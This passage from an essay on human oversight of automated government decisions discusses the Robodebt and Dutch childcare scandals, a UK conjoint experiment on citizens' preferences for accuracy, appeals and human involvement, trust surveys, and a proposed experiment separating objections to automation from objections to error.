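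Giving officials enough time is the most expensive condition for effective human review. In late 2016 Robodebt's software was sending 20,000 letters a week. Spending just half an hour on each case would have taken 10,000 hours a week, the work of roughly 270 full-time staff. Proper review would have used up much of the saving that made the scheme attractive, and agencies under pressure to cut costs will often be tempted to cut back on review.

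Green concedes that how good human oversight can get is an open empirical question. One promising technique is to have the official make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Agencies could also ask staff for written reasons when they override the system, though this may discourage overrides unless accepting the system's output takes similar effort.

Some arguments for keeping a person involved do not depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with preventing discrimination, but it also treats accountability and empathy as forms of fairness. On that view, a reviewer who never improves a decision could still be worth having, because the person affected can explain herself to someone. This view is closer to the strong form of the human responsibility norm, and whether it is persuasive depends partly on what the public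 wants.

### What people choose when accuracy varies

Surveys on human oversight usually find that people want it, as Chaney's did in her constituency. But respondents may want it because they expect the software to make mistakes. A conjoint experiment addresses this by asking people to choose between imaginary systems whose features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

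Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran an experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Everyone compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas, then five pairs for deciding residents' parking permits. For the parking permits, half of the respondents read that officials had little discretion and the others read that officials had a lot. The systems differed in how much of the decision the computer made (between 25 and 100 per cent) and how many of its decisions were correct (80, 90 or 99 per cent).

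The table gives the estimated effect of some of these features on the probability that a respondent would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Computer makes 25% of the decision instead of all of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

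People preferred more human involvement in visa decisions, but accuracy mattered more than four times as much. The 3-point effect for parking permits is only weakly significant, and the 1-point effect is indistinguishable from zero. Where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents slightly preferred the official to make only a quarter of the decision. Perhaps they suspected that a council employee with so much discretion would treat people unequally.

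Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of inaccurate systems, but found little evidence that it did. Their estimates also help show why people want a human involved. If people wanted one only to catch errors, their preference should have faded when the computer was right 99 per cent of the time. The estimates show no clear sign that it did, which gives the strong form of the norm a little support. But the effect was small to begin with, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it shrank by half.

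The appeal result may matter more. Systems without a right to appeal scored 9 to 12 points lower, a much larger drop than when the computer made the whole decision. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether a decision could be changed afterwards, which is one part of the human responsibility norm, than about how much of the work an official did. They were not told who would hear the appeal.

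The experiment is a limited guide to Robodebt. An administrator processed the application in every version, even when the computer made the entire decision, so respondents could not choose or reject a system without people. The accuracy figures described only the computer, so respondents had to guess how reliable the official was. A parking permit also matters much less than a debt notice for several thousand dollars, and most respondents would never need a British visa.

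Preferences also depend on the service. Gesk and Leyer, in *Artificial intelligence in public services*, tested six scenarios with 329 participants, who preferred AI to humans for general public services but humans for specific ones. Welfare agencies do both kinds of work, such as updating an address and deciding whether an illness excuses a missed appointment.

### Trust before and after the scandals

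Australians' trust in the federal government rose when the Robodebt scandal became public, though one might expect it to have fallen if the scandal had turned people against automated government. The Scanlon Foundation's annual survey found that the share who trusted the government to do the right thing all or most of the time rose from a little over a third in 2019 to more than half in July 2020. During that period the government ended income averaging, promised refunds and apologised. By 2024 the share was back to about a third.

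Dutch trust in parliament also rose in 2020. About half of the people surveyed by Statistics Netherlands said they trusted the lower house, more than in 2019, although journalists had been reporting on the childcare scandal for two years. Trust fell sharply after the cabinet resigned, and by 2023 it was well below its 2019 level.

In both countries people rallied behind their governments early in the pandemic, and that support later wore off, so the Australian figures are not evidence that admitting to Robodebt made the government popular. The Dutch decline also coincided with lockdowns, a record-long cabinet formation, disputes over farming and gas extraction, and high energy prices. Australia had a change of government and a rising cost of living. The scandals may well have contributed to the later falls, but national averages cannot separate their effect from the effects of these other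 events.

The questions are also too general, since a person can distrust parliament because of the childcare scandal without having any opinion on software. Better evidence would come from surveys that followed the same people over time, named the tax authority or the welfare agency, and compared recipients who had received a false debt with similar people who had not. Even those surveys would not separate the effect of automation from the effect of being wronged by the government.

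### Separating automation from error

People who say they oppose automated decisions after a scandal may really be objecting to false, unlawful or needlessly harsh ones.

An experiment could separate these objections by describing the same decision to different groups and changing one feature at a time. Four comparisons would be especially useful:

- A correct and lawful debt, calculated either by an official or by software. If people object more to the software's debt, they dislike automation itself.
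- A false debt, again from either source. This would show whether people forgive an official's mistake more easily than a machine's.
- A correct decision under a harsh rule and under a lenient one, such as reclaiming €9,000 or €90 for the same shortfall. This would show how much of the anger concerns the policy.
- A decision by software for which a named minister answers and must provide a remedy, and one for which nobody does. If naming the minister removes the objection, people want accountability more than a human decision-maker.

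Participants would also have to believe the accuracy figures they read. Someone who remembers Robodebt may doubt that a government computer is right 99 per cent of the time. If she then prefers an official, it could still be because she expects the official to make fewer mistakes.

Existing studies cover parts of this. Horvath and colleagues varied accuracy and human involvement separately, but they asked people to choose between procedures, without showing them a wrong or unlawful decision or varying who would answer for the result. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung came closer to the second comparison in *Algorithmic transference* (2023). They found that people who learn that one government algorithm failed readily expect other algorithms to fail. People generalise less from one official's mistake to other officials, apparently because they see algorithms as more alike than humans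 are.

This could explain why a scandal over simple arithmetic made people suspicious of very different systems. But the suspicion still rests on a belief that machines make mistakes, and good performance could in principle correct that belief. The strong form of the norm requires that people still prefer an answerable human after they accept that the machine is at least as good. The small preference in the British visa experiment is consistent with this. The behaviour of the Dutch civil servants who resisted stereotyped advice neither supports nor undermines it, because the advice conflicted with other evidence.
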